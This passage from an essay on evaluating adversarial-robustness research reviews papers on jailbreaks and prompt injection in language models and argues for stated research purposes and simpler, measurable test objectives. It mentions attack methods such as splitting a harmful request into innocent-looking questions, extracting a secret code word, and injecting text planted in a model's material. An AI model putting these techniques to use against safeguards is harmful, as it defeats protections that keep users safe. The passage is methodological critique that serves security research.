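Better tests don't help much if they address an unimportant question. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defence papers studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for instance, usually has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of some original. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues presented evidence from industry that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and asked researchers to consider attackers' costs and work more closely with companies.

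Carlini and colleagues concede much of this in their 2019 guide. They call the usual limit on pixel changes "highly limited" and note that real attackers may have little financial reason to fool a self-driving car. For malware, the size of a change hardly matters as long as the program still does harm.

The guide's main reply is that an exact limit makes progress measurable, and that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. This argument is convincing when an attacker can make those small changes, but less so when the attacker can only hold an object up to a camera and can't set each pixel. The guide also gives reasons for the research that don't depend on attackers, such as finding rare failures and comparing models with people, who are much harder to fool with small changes. The call for realism therefore applies most strongly to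 papers that claim to improve security.

A designer can also use realism to justify a weak test. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence makes the defence more likely to pass, which lowers $q$ in the model above without making the defence any better. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 to show that some detectors failed even then. The 2019 guide reports that they came to regret not making that purpose clear, and it asks researchers to stop citing their paper to justify assuming such an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues' emphasis on costs offers some protection, because a designer would have to explain why a real attacker couldn't afford to learn about the defence.

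### Security or science

Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it aims to find security problems in real systems or to understand the science, and they want reviewers to judge it by that aim. A single demonstration can be valuable for finding security problems, while for scientific understanding they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions. Their position paper appeared at a workshop in 2025 and, with much the same argument, at ICML in 2026 under the harsher title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

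Rando and colleagues start from image research, where a decade of work hasn't fully solved even the much easier problem of defending against small changes to images. Security problems in language models are harder to define, and the models are harder to attack and test. Some newer research also gives the attacker more power. For example, models meant to resist retraining must withstand an attacker who can change the model itself as well as its input. Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't make progress on narrow, formal problems have little hope of making progress on broader ones.

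One of the four opposing views they list is that jailbreaks should be a simpler problem than misclassification. They answer that it remains hard to define what the model must never do, because a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

Another objection to the paper's proposal, and perhaps the best one, is that the field has finally begun to study the right problem. Researchers could have invented an artificial version of jailbreaking, with a short fixed space for the attacker's text, but most chose to study attackers as they are. A formal problem is only useful if researchers learn something about the real one by solving it, and they could spend another decade on a puzzle that no attacker cares about. The image literature also shows that a clear definition doesn't guarantee good tests, since all thirteen defences in the 2020 study concerned well-defined problems.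 But the clear definitions did let the retesters prove that those defences had failed, which is much harder when success depends on a judge's opinion.

A third view is that companies can make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with filters and other protections. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system whose parts are secret, and that secrecy has led to serious breaches elsewhere in computing. Their criticism also applies to Anthropic, which sells language models and which two of the four authors list as their employer.

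The last view is that newer models are harder to attack, so the field is already making progress. Rando and colleagues accept that ordinary attacks may be failing more often, but they say the worst case has barely improved and that poor tests make progress hard to see. Evidence from late 2026 supports parts of both positions. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed prompt injections had stopped being a useful test by mid-2025, and that human testers may be running out of successful attacks on the Gemini models. Their AI agents still found attacks that worked, including on models that had seemed robust in public tests. Attackers now need more skill or computation, which is progress for practical security even though the worst case is still bad. The results also weaken Rando and colleagues' premise that people find better attacks on language models than automated methods do.

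Stating a paper's purpose would take authors almost no effort, but the effect would depend on reviewers. For papers with a security purpose, it could reduce the reward for raising a known attack's success rate by a few points, since the first demonstration already showed the vulnerability. For papers with a scientific purpose, authors would benefit from running a strict test only if reviewers also valued clear negative results.

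### Simpler objectives

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) object to vague definitions, evaluations that others can't repeat, and the rewards for high attack success rates on companies' closed models. They propose splitting the broad aim of making models safe under attack into smaller problems, with results that researchers can measure, reproduce and compare.

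One concern is that jailbreak tests don't separate poor training from a successful attack on good training. If a film studio's chatbot reveals an ending it was meant to keep secret, its developers may have trained it poorly, or a clever prompt may have overcome good training. A simpler test would give the chatbot a random code word, confirm that it keeps the word secret in ordinary conversation, and then count how often an attack extracts it. A program could check the result, and other teams could repeat the test on an open model.

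The test by Kurakin and colleagues works in a similar way. Its goals are harmless, so a model can't pass by detecting that an action looks dangerous. The test therefore measures whether the model follows its user's instructions rather than text planted in its material.

However, a simple objective may leave out what people care about. For example, a chatbot could reveal a code word in a riddle, and a program that looks for exact matches would miss it. A model that resists harmless prompt injections might still help someone make a weapon. A set of simple tests could cover more of the problem, but researchers would still have to show that good results on them predict safety in use.

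Simpler objectives would make weak tests riskier for a defence's designers. Retesters wouldn't need to hire judges or guess at missing details, and the designers would find it harder to dispute the result. This would raise $L$, the model's term for the expected loss from a later break. Designers would still lose a paper if their own strict test broke the defence, but they would gain less by leaving that discovery to someone else.
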